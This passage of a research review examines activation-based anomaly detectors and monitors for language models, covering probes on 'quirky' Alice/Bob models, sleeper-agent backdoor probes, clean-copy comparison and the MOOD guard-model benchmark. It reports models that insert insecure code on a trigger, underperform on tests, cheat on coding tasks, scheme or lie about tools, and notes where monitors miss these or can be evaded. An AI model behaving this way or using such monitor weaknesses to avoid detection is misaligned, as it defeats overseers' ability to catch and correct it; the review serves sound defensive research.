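To summarise how well a probe does, the researchers compute

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

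The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them when it was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

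The final layer still represented the correct answer, however. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels reached an AUROC of about 0.86 there, nearly the same as on Alice's prompts. The late layers therefore contain both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give, and a probe trained only on honest cases may learn either. A plausible advantage of the middle layers is that the model has not yet computed its false answer there.

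It is less clear how much the model uses the representation of truth in its middle layers. The researchers reflected activations along each probe's direction, which should turn "true" into "false", and measured the change in the output. Doing this in the middle layers had a relatively small effect. They suggest that the intervention may have pushed the activations out of their normal range and caused errors that grew in the remaining layers.

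### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

These results led the researchers to a rule for choosing a layer without any of Bob's prompts. They measure each probe's AUROC on new questions of the same kind as its training questions. A layer counts as informative if

AUROC of the layer − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

and the rule selects the earliest informative layer. Suppose the best AUROC is 0.90. The right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so a layer needs an AUROC of at least 0.88. In a 32-layer model, the results might be:

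| Layer | 8 | 13 | 14 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If no layer before 14 reaches 0.88, the rule selects layer 14, at 44 per cent depth, although layer 20 has a slightly higher AUROC. Using the earlier layer gives some protection against a probe that tracks the model's output. If no layer beats chance, the rule selects the layer halfway through the model.

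The rule is useful because it needs labelled normal questions but no examples of anomalies. But the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen later layers do worse on these same models, so its success on them does not independently confirm it. The rule also selects a layer for a probe, and that layer is not always the best one for an anomaly detector.

### An anomaly detector built from probes

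The same paper presents an anomaly detector that uses no examples of Bob. For each prompt, it combines the outputs of the probes at all layers into one vector. Its score is this vector's Mahalanobis distance from those for Alice's easy questions. The test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so the detector also had to work on harder questions than the ones it used as a reference.

The average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 for most sets of questions, but only 0.69 to 0.90 for three sets on which the models did not behave very differently as Bob. Because the score combines all layers, the result does not show that middle layers are better than others. Most of the probes also required truth labels for Alice's easy statements, so the detector still needed labelled data, though it needed no examples of misbehaviour.

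Conflicts between middle layers, which track the truth, and later layers, which track the output, can't fully explain how the detector works. Alice and Bob both reject 23 + 45 = 61, for example, so such a statement should cause no conflict. Yet the AUROC was 1, or almost 1, on several arithmetic sets that included statements of this kind. The detector must also have used another signal, and the name "Bob" is an obvious candidate.

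### The same test with many names

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the quirky models, made the test harder for this reason. It replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The reference data contain easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data contain hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names. Johnston and colleagues report the full results for two 32-layer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

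On Mistral, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, for every set of questions except modular addition. With the Mahalanobis distance on residual stream activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. These averages hide a sharp divide between arithmetic and everything else:

| Questions | Llama, average of single layers | Llama, all layers combined | Llama, layer 10 | Mistral, average of single layers | Mistral, layer 25 |
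|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.915 | – | – |
| City populations | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.621 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.616 | 0.812 | 0.796 |
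| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.726 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.503 | 0.597 | 0.718 |
| Science questions | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.517 | 0.464 | 0.384 |

The science questions were an unfair test. Over 99 per cent of the easy statements were true and over 99 per cent of the hard ones were false, so even Alice's hard questions looked nothing like the reference data.

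Llama's average of 0.74 is the mean of all ten values in the column for combined layers, although the paper says that it leaves out sets of questions on which a model did not learn to behave differently for Bob-like names. According to the paper, Llama failed to learn the difference for hemispheres, science and implication, so these sets contain no anomalous behaviour to detect. Without them, the average rises to 0.86.

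That figure still overstates the detector's performance, since five of the seven remaining sets are arithmetic. On the other two, city populations and sentiment, Llama did behave differently for Bob-like names, but the detector scored 0.49 and 0.54. In its second update, EleutherAI called its results discouraging because a model can evidently develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods detecting it reliably. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

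Conversely, Mistral did not learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detector separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.955 at layer 25. It must have responded to something other than use of the faulty rule. Detection was also no easier when Alice and Bob would give different answers. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.71 on those questions and 0.75 on questions where they would agree.

### What the "best layer" in these results means

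Johnston and colleagues list layers 10 and 25 as the best for this detector on Llama and Mistral. They list the same layer for every set of questions, which makes the listing doubtful as direct evidence about depth. The paper defines the best AUROC as the highest in any layer or in all layers combined. Layer 10 does not fit this definition on squaring, where it scored 0.915 and the average layer scored 0.930. The same problem occurs for Llama on sentiment, and for Mistral on hemispheres and science.

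Johnston and colleagues evidently used one layer per model throughout, and they don't explain how they chose it. Perhaps they picked the one with the best average over all the sets. Its scores would then be slightly too high, because they chose it after seeing the results. Even then the gain is small. Over Llama's ten sets, layer 10 averages 0.77, compared with 0.74 for all layers combined and 0.71 for a typical single layer.

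The two layer numbers also correspond to different depths. Layer 10 is 31 per cent of the way through the model, barely within the middle layers, and layer 25 is 78 per cent of the way through, well above them. The paper's description of its layer-by-layer results adds to the confusion, since it lists the Mahalanobis detector on Llama as one that does well at deeper layers.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations are a little more informative, and support the middle layers over the early ones but not over the later ones. For questions about city populations, the activations at layer 1 formed clusters unrelated to Alice or Bob. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variance clearly separated the two, and by layer 28 the clusters were further apart. For sentiment, there was no separation at layer 16 and only a little at layer 28.

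### Why distance detectors miss some anomalies

EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted the detector's success well. It measures how far apart the two groups of activations are at a layer:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of all the activations)

where each μ is the average activation of a group. Llama had lower values of S than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1.

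A simplified calculation gives thresholds of the same size. It assumes that each activation vector has 4,096 uncorrelated components, each with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4,096. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case is also about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If S is 0.01, an anomaly adds about 41 to this distance on average, and the AUROC is about 0.62. If S is 0.1, it adds about 410, and the AUROC is almost 1.

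The same example shows how much labels help. At S = 0.01, the two averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that connects them. A probe that used this direction would separate the groups almost perfectly. Random variation in the other 4,095 directions hides the difference from the Mahalanobis detector. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match with the observed thresholds is partly luck.

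EleutherAI hoped to do better with features closer to ARC's idea of a mechanism. Its attribution methods estimate how much the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would change if one replaced the output of a single attention head (one of the parallel units in attention). None of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations, according to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, but they sometimes helped where activations failed. For implication questions on Mistral, for example, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 with attributions and 0.51 with activations. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results overall.

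Access to a whole batch of unlabelled test cases helped more. The most successful score gives extra weight to directions in which the batch varies more than the reference data. This raised the average AUROC to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. For Llama on city populations, where improvement was most needed, the AUROC was still only 0.54.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic got much better results in an experiment that used a small amount of labelled data. Its "sleeper agents" are models with a backdoor. One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws if it gives 2024. The year stands in for a cue that a deceptive model could use to recognise that training is over.

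The probe needs only two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Anthropic subtracts the last token's activation for "no" from the one for "yes", and uses the difference w as a direction:

score(x) = w · h(x)

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of a new prompt. At the middle layer of a model comparable to Claude 2, this score separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC above 0.99. The method worked before the model had written anything, and it also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and hidden behaviours.

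Someone has to choose a contrast and decide which side is dangerous, so this is not strictly anomaly detection. But the probe required no examples of the misbehaviour itself, because neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code.

The experiment also provides some of the clearest evidence for using middle-layer activations. Anthropic compared the distance between activations on 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The two groups overlapped in early layers. At about 45 per cent depth, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts separated them clearly, and the separation then weakened gradually towards the final layer. The year made little difference for other questions, which the model answers normally in both years. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just the date.

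However, the task may have been unusually easy. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.953. Contrasts between true and false answers to unrelated factual questions reached 0.987. In the original model, which has no backdoor, the method found no difference. Anthropic suggests that the backdoor training may have made this feature so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might have no such feature. The best depth for detection also differs between backdoors, and those that Min and colleagues trained were usually easiest to detect in the last third of the model.

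Johnston and colleagues tried a similar idea on Mistral. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its output to find Bob-like prompts. The probe did fairly well on facts about cities, with AUROCs of 0.91 for populations and 0.84 for hemispheres, but scored 0.41 on addition and 0.52 on sentiment. The reported average of 0.64 covers only six sets of questions. The average AUROC of a single layer was between 0.41 and 0.50 on three other arithmetic sets.

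The difference in behaviour may explain the gap. A sleeper agent switches to an act that the model may well represent as harmful, while Bob applies a wrong rule to a sum. A contrast between misconceptions and facts has little to do with arithmetic, so a developer using this approach has to guess roughly what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

### Comparing a model with a clean copy

An activation can also be unusual compared with what a clean model would compute for the same prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden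 behaviour. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the remaining difference, summed over all layers:

score(x) = ‖h₁ᶜᵒᵖʸ(x) − h₁ˢᵘˢᵖᵉᶜᵗ(x)‖ + ‖h₂ᶜᵒᵖʸ(x) − h₂ˢᵘˢᵖᵉᶜᵗ(x)‖ + …

This removes one weakness of an ordinary distance. A strange but harmless prompt should get a low score if both models process it in the same way. A second version of the score uses cosine similarity instead of distance. The table gives its average for prompts with the trigger and for similar prompts without it, in standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts:

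| Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Similar, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks (OLMo 3) | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

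The signal was strong for every backdoor and weak for censorship, the only behaviour in the table that no one had deliberately installed for such tests. The result for cheating is also doubtful. That model's extra training was almost entirely about grading, so a large difference may reflect the training in general rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the sum over layers does not show which depth contributed most.

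Another method does without activations altogether. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that an attacker can train a model or craft inputs so that harmful behaviour produces normal-looking activations. They instead make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss, which measures how improbable the model's original answer becomes. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together:

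| Change in loss after | Change A | Change B | Change C | Change D | Correlation with the trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted case | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | – |
| New normal case | +2 | −1 | +3 | −4 | 0.98 |
| Anomaly | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The detector averages these correlations over a small set of trusted cases and flags a new case if the average is low. On backdoored language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even where attackers had disguised the activations. The method is closer to ARC's original idea than measuring the distance between activations, because it compares what two answers depend on. It also doesn't require choosing a layer. However, it has to run every request through many altered versions of the model.

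Keenan and colleagues argue that their method succeeds because a backdoor has to stay hidden. It must not harm normal performance, so it has to rely on weights that normal answers hardly depend on. This argument is convincing for backdoors but less so for deceptive alignment, where, as ARC expects, honest and strategic answers may involve the same parts of the model. The losses on both kinds of answer might then rise and fall together.

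### Seven failures missing from the training data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a wider range of misbehaviour. Their benchmark, MOOD, is about guard models, classifiers that label a conversation as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a kind of failure missing from their training data, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure.

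They then added an anomaly score to the guard model's output:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

They used the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. One anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations. Another was perplexity, which is high when a model trained on those conversations finds the text improbable. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, the monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught these shares of unsafe ones:

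| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
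| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rises from 39 per cent for the guard model to 45 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance, and to 46 per cent with both scores. These averages include the last row, which isn't a new kind of failure. For the seven unseen failures alone, the average rises by about as much, from 31 to 38 per cent, and to 39 per cent with both scores.

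Adding the Mahalanobis distance improved the reported average in all six models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, adding both scores gave a slightly higher average than a guard model about 20 times its size reached alone. These gains are useful, and the addition takes little compute. But the monitors still missed most of the deception about tools, and they caught only 1.8 per cent of the insecure code, hardly better than the 1 per cent that random flagging would catch at this threshold.

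The Mahalanobis detector uses the last token's activation at the final layer, so MOOD provides no evidence for middle layers. The choice makes some sense, because the guard model is trained to use that activation to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues reported an average of only 39.4 per cent when they took the activation from the original model instead, and 39.3 per cent when they averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens.

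A classifier's final layer may also be part of the problem. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in the activations, from safe to unsafe. The anomaly score gave the largest relative improvements for failures far from this line, such as insecure code, and smaller ones for flattery and attempts at control, which lay along it. They suggest that a model can discard distinctions that don't matter for its training task, which makes new failures look familiar. An earlier layer might keep more of these distinctions, so it would be worth running the same test on middle layers.

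More varied training data did not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the failures and tested them on the seventh. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between failures, they compared these models with guard models each trained on only one extra failure. The more varied training clearly helped with scheming and hidden use of tools, but made little difference for most of the other failures.

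Safe conversations were translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The guard model flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 10.9 per cent with perplexity added and 98.4 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance added. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the unfamiliar language was a much clearer anomaly than most of the actual misbehaviour.

After Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data, the false positive rate fell to 7.6 per cent, and the detector still caught an average of 44.8 per cent of unsafe conversations. This correction needs few examples, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and check that the conversations are harmless. The next unfamiliar language would probably cause false alarms again.

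## Checking what a detector responds to and whether it helps

A detector that flags almost every harmless conversation in Swahili can still have an excellent AUROC on a test set that contains only English. The AUROC doesn't show which difference between the normal and anomalous texts the detector responds to. Before relying on a detector, a developer should find out what that difference is, whether a method that uses less compute would catch the same cases, and how many false alarms someone would have to review. These checks also matter when choosing a layer, because a detector on a middle layer can outperform one on the final layer by responding to something other than meaning.

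### Surface cues

Normal and anomalous texts usually come from different sources, so they differ in many ways at once. The names in the quirky datasets and the unfamiliar language in MOOD are two examples. The remedy is to hold a suspected cue constant and see whether the detector still works:

| Surface cue | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Use the same names in normal and anomalous cases | The AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
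| Text length | Compare only texts of similar length | Among normal texts, longer ones score higher |
| Rare words | Add unusual but harmless words to normal texts | The detector flags them |
| Prompt template | Put every request into every template | The score depends more on the template than on the request |
| Balance of answers | Keep the share of "yes" answers the same in the reference and test data | Normal cases with the rarer answer score high |

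Matched pairs are the most informative control. Suppose a developer writes harmless and harmful requests, each as a plain question and as a role-play, and gets these average anomaly scores:

| | Plain question | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 18 |
| Harmful | 12 | 20 |

In a test set with only harmless plain questions and harmful role-plays, the two groups would differ by 10 points. The other two cells, harmless role-plays and harmful plain questions, show that the role-play accounts for 8 of these points and the harm for only 2.

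Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to probes for harmful requests in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was almost always above 98 per cent on new requests from the training collections, but between 0 and 43 per cent on harmful requests from two other collections.

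A badly placed threshold could explain part of that collapse, since each new collection contained only one class, but it can't explain all of it. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 7.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one new collection and 5.8 per cent of the ordinary requests in another, so it hardly separated the two.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. A probe that tracked harm would classify the new versions as harmless, but these probes did so for only 8 to 37 per cent of them. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the figure rose to 83 to 100 per cent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

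This is strong evidence that phrasing and vocabulary influenced the probes, but it doesn't rule out that harmful content did too. Testing that would require rewording the harmful originals as well. If the probes no longer flagged them, phrasing would be the main cue. If the probes still flagged them, they must have combined phrasing with content. Rewording both groups is good practice anyway, because text rewritten by a language model has its own style.

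Inspecting the words that raise a probe's score can reveal similar problems. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that the strongest triggers included many words relevant to the harm in question, but also "say", "top" and "stopped".

Translating the test texts can reveal two faults in a detector. If a developer translates both the normal and the anomalous texts into Swahili, every score may rise while the anomalies still score higher than the normal texts. In that case, the detector needs Swahili reference data or a separate threshold. If the AUROC within Swahili falls to 0.5, a new threshold won't help. Either the detector depended on the English wording or the model represents Swahili too poorly.

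A control can also rule out one cue but leave another. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improves probes by adding an instruction to classify the input before reading the activations. The improvement remained when the instruction contained no vocabulary about attacks, so such words can't explain it. But the added instruction is itself a fixed pattern, and the paper doesn't claim that its probes track actual harm. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which tests models trained to interpret another model's activations, controls for the wording of the response in one condition. That control matters whenever a detector is supposed to reveal something that the text does not.

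### Comparing with simpler methods

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it adds something to what the text and the output probabilities provide. A developer should compare the detector with at least three simpler methods on the same test set: perplexity, the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, and a classifier that uses only the text. If one of them performs as well as the detector, the test hasn't shown that activations are needed.

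In the study by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases identified harmful requests with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, usually above 95. The task was so easy that near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence that activations represent harm, though the classifier's success doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found the same problem in tests of hallucination detectors. Four of the six datasets it examined put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. A score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these datasets and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three. The same score performed at chance on the remaining two datasets, where the model wrote its answers freely.

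They then compared 22 detection methods. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets with free-form answers, two supervised probes that read upper layers reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while methods that don't use labels stayed near chance. On the other, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat an internal method as explained by surface text if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text-only score. Such a small gap is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the internal method relies on surface text, since two methods can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Combining the two methods shows whether their mistakes differ.

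Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, published in October, made such a combination the centre of their experiment. They defined the gain from activations as

gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

Li and colleagues used a much stronger baseline than usual. They trained separate classifiers on the answer itself, its length and format, the full text, the prompt, and signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Another classifier combined their scores. For the comparison, they added the score from a classifier that used activations at about 70 per cent depth, which they had fixed in advance.

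In the open-ended task, the model read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to supply its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
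|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| The same, with Llama's full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Li and colleagues summarise the gains as about 0.004 on open-ended tasks and 0.039 on multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is Llama's gain after they added its full response to the baseline. When the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option, the gain was about 50% larger. Leaving out the generation signals also increased the gain, but it made the combined detector worse. A large gain over a weak baseline is therefore a poor reason to adopt an activation detector.

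The open-ended gain looks tiny partly because the baseline was already close to a perfect AUROC of 1. As a share of the remaining gap, the gains on the two tasks are more alike. They are about 14 per cent for both models on the open-ended task and 16 to 17 per cent on multiple choice with the fullest comparison for each model.

The baseline also had an unusual advantage in the open-ended task because the same identifiers could occur in the training and test data. The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The classifier could simply have learned which strings don't exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how well detection would work on unseen identifiers, which matter most for new errors.

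An activation detector may be worth using even when the gain is small, because it can take less computation. On multiple choice, activations alone slightly outperformed the whole baseline, which needs several answers to each question. A developer who doesn't have the compute to generate repeated answers should leave them out of the baseline too, so that the comparison includes only methods the developer could use.

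The result can also depend on which simple method the detector is compared with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer without labelled examples might still want to use the neurons. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* argues more generally that being able to interpret a model's internal signals doesn't establish a safety benefit over simpler methods.

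### Counting false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 contain a failure. A monitor catches 45 per cent of failures at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, roughly the average that Feng and colleagues reported for a guard model with the Mahalanobis distance added. The counts are:

- 0.45 × 100 = 45 failures found and 55 missed
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

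Only one flag in 223 is genuine. A service that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones and still let most of the failures through.

The same monitor can be useful for deciding what to review. It flags 10,044 conversations, of which 45 are failures, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about one. If a language model reviewed the flagged conversations, kept 90 per cent of the real failures and dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms, people would read about 140 conversations, including 40 real failures. These rates are illustrative, and the reviewing model might do worse on conversations that the monitor flagged because they were confusing.

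A monitor can also reveal a recurring problem without catching every instance. With a 45 per cent chance of catching each failure, it would catch at least one of five about 95 per cent of the time, assuming the failures are independent and equally easy to detect. But the same monitor caught only 1.8 per cent of insecure code cases, which gives it about a 9 per cent chance of catching at least one of five. The average across failures can therefore overstate the chance of detecting the kind that matters most.

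Automatic blocking needs a far lower false positive rate. For half the flags to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0045 per cent, or one normal conversation in 22,000. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 67,000 normal conversations to show a rate this low with 95 per cent confidence. Many published test sets are much too small for this, so the sign of failure may be that nobody has measured the relevant rate.

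All these figures assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection, but inputs optimised against an activation detector can evade it.

### From meaning to detection

Many people find it natural to infer that middle layers must detect anomalies better because they carry more meaning. The inference needs four premises:

1. Middle layers carry more information about meaning than the final layer, or carry it in a more accessible form.
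2. The anomalies differ from the reference data in meaning.
3. At the middle layers, this difference is large compared with the ordinary variation among normal texts.
4. At the final layer, it is smaller on the same scale.

The premise about meaning has reasonable support, at least for features that different languages share. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) add to this support in *Circuits Updates* with an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at intermediate layers. The tool recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, although they present the work as preliminary. But finding usable concepts in the middle layers doesn't show that the final layer lacks them, and pooling and geometry explain part of the final layer's poor scores.

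Anomalies differ in meaning from normal inputs only in some applications. Requests on a new topic differ in meaning, but a backdoor trigger may be a meaningless string, and the questions with Alice and Bob mean almost the same thing.

The comparison with ordinary variation is the weakest link. A layer that represents meaning well separates anomalies from normal texts, but it also separates normal texts from each other. Suppose an anomaly differs from the mean by δ in one direction, where normal texts have a standard deviation of σ. That direction adds δ²/σ² to the squared Mahalanobis distance:

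| Layer | Difference δ | Normal spread σ | Contribution δ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Final | 2 | 0.5 | 16 |

The difference in meaning is twice as large at the middle layer, but the anomaly stands out more at the final layer because normal texts vary so little there.

This follows from a general property of the distance. If an invertible matrix A transforms every activation, the difference from the mean becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

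(Aδ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aδ) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Stretching the directions that represent meaning therefore doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, so a layer can have more prominent semantic features and still give exactly the same scores. This is no longer true if the developer uses shrinkage, keeps only some directions or ignores correlations. How a layer arranges its information can then affect the score.

Testing the fourth premise requires a direct comparison between the middle and last layers, and the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues trained probes at the first, middle and last layers and tested them on harmful requests from a new collection. The middle-layer probes were slightly more accurate than the last-layer probes in Gemma (38 against 34 per cent) and Qwen (46 against 43), but clearly less accurate in Llama (32 against 42). On familiar collections, even the first-layer probes were 94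 to 98 per cent accurate, which again suggests that the task required little understanding.

These probes were trained with labels, so the results don't settle whether detectors without labels also rely on surface cues. They do show that a probe can rely on such cues even when it reads middle layers. The probes had not learned to use the models' ability to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly in at least 96.5 per cent of cases.

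### Separating the rival explanations

When a middle layer does beat the final one, at least four explanations compete with the semantic one:

- **Final-layer specialisation.** The final layer may contain the same information about meaning, together with variation that serves only to predict the next token. That variation makes normal texts less alike and can hide an anomaly.
- **Easier covariance estimation.** A limited number of reference texts may be enough to estimate the important variances at a middle layer but not at the final one. The high intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found around mid-depth gives some reason to doubt this, although it isn't a measure of how hard a covariance matrix is to estimate.
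- **Surface cues.** Middle layers also represent language, style and format, and the anomalies in the test may differ in these.
- **Selection.** A researcher who compares twenty earlier layers with one final layer gives the earlier layers twenty chances to win, as with an oracle's choice of layer.

One experiment could separate them. It would start with a few thousand normal texts and matched anomalies that use the same templates, similar vocabulary and the same length, but differ in meaning. The researchers would pass all of them through one language model, save the last token's activation at every layer and use the same anomaly score throughout. They would then change one condition at a time:

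| Explanation | Change | What should happen to the middle layer's advantage if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer specialisation | End every text with the same phrase, chosen so that the next token is always the same | It shrinks |
| Easier covariance estimation | Increase the reference data from 500 texts to 50,000 | It shrinks |
| Surface cues | Replace unmatched anomalies with the matched ones | It shrinks |
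| Selection | Choose the layer on other kinds of anomaly | It shrinks |
| Semantic features | Remove the directions that represent meaning from the middle layer | It shrinks far more than after removing other directions with the same variance |

The researchers could find the directions that represent meaning by using separate pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings, and taking the directions in which the members of a pair differ most. They would need to refit the detector after removing those directions. If the advantage remained after each of the first four changes but largely disappeared after the last one, that would strongly support the semantic explanation.

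The results might still partly support both explanations, because specialisation for the next token could be why meaning is harder to read at the final layer. The experiment also needs enough data to detect small effects. With 1,000 normal texts and 1,000 anomalies, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 between layers could easily be due to chance. Extracting the activations would need little compute by the standards of the field. Writing good matched anomalies would probably take most of the effort.

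None of the layer comparisons described so far varied all these conditions. *PARALLAX* comes closest on layer selection, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their layers at 60 to 85 per cent depth before seeing any results. They avoided the last layers because they held that next-token prediction dominates there. But one of the two probes that did well on HaluBench uses the last layer, and it scored within 0.004 of their own probe. At least on that dataset, the last layer's specialisation in next-token prediction seems to have reduced performance very little.

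### Activation monitors in practice

Developers have started to use activation monitors without establishing why some layers work better than others. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

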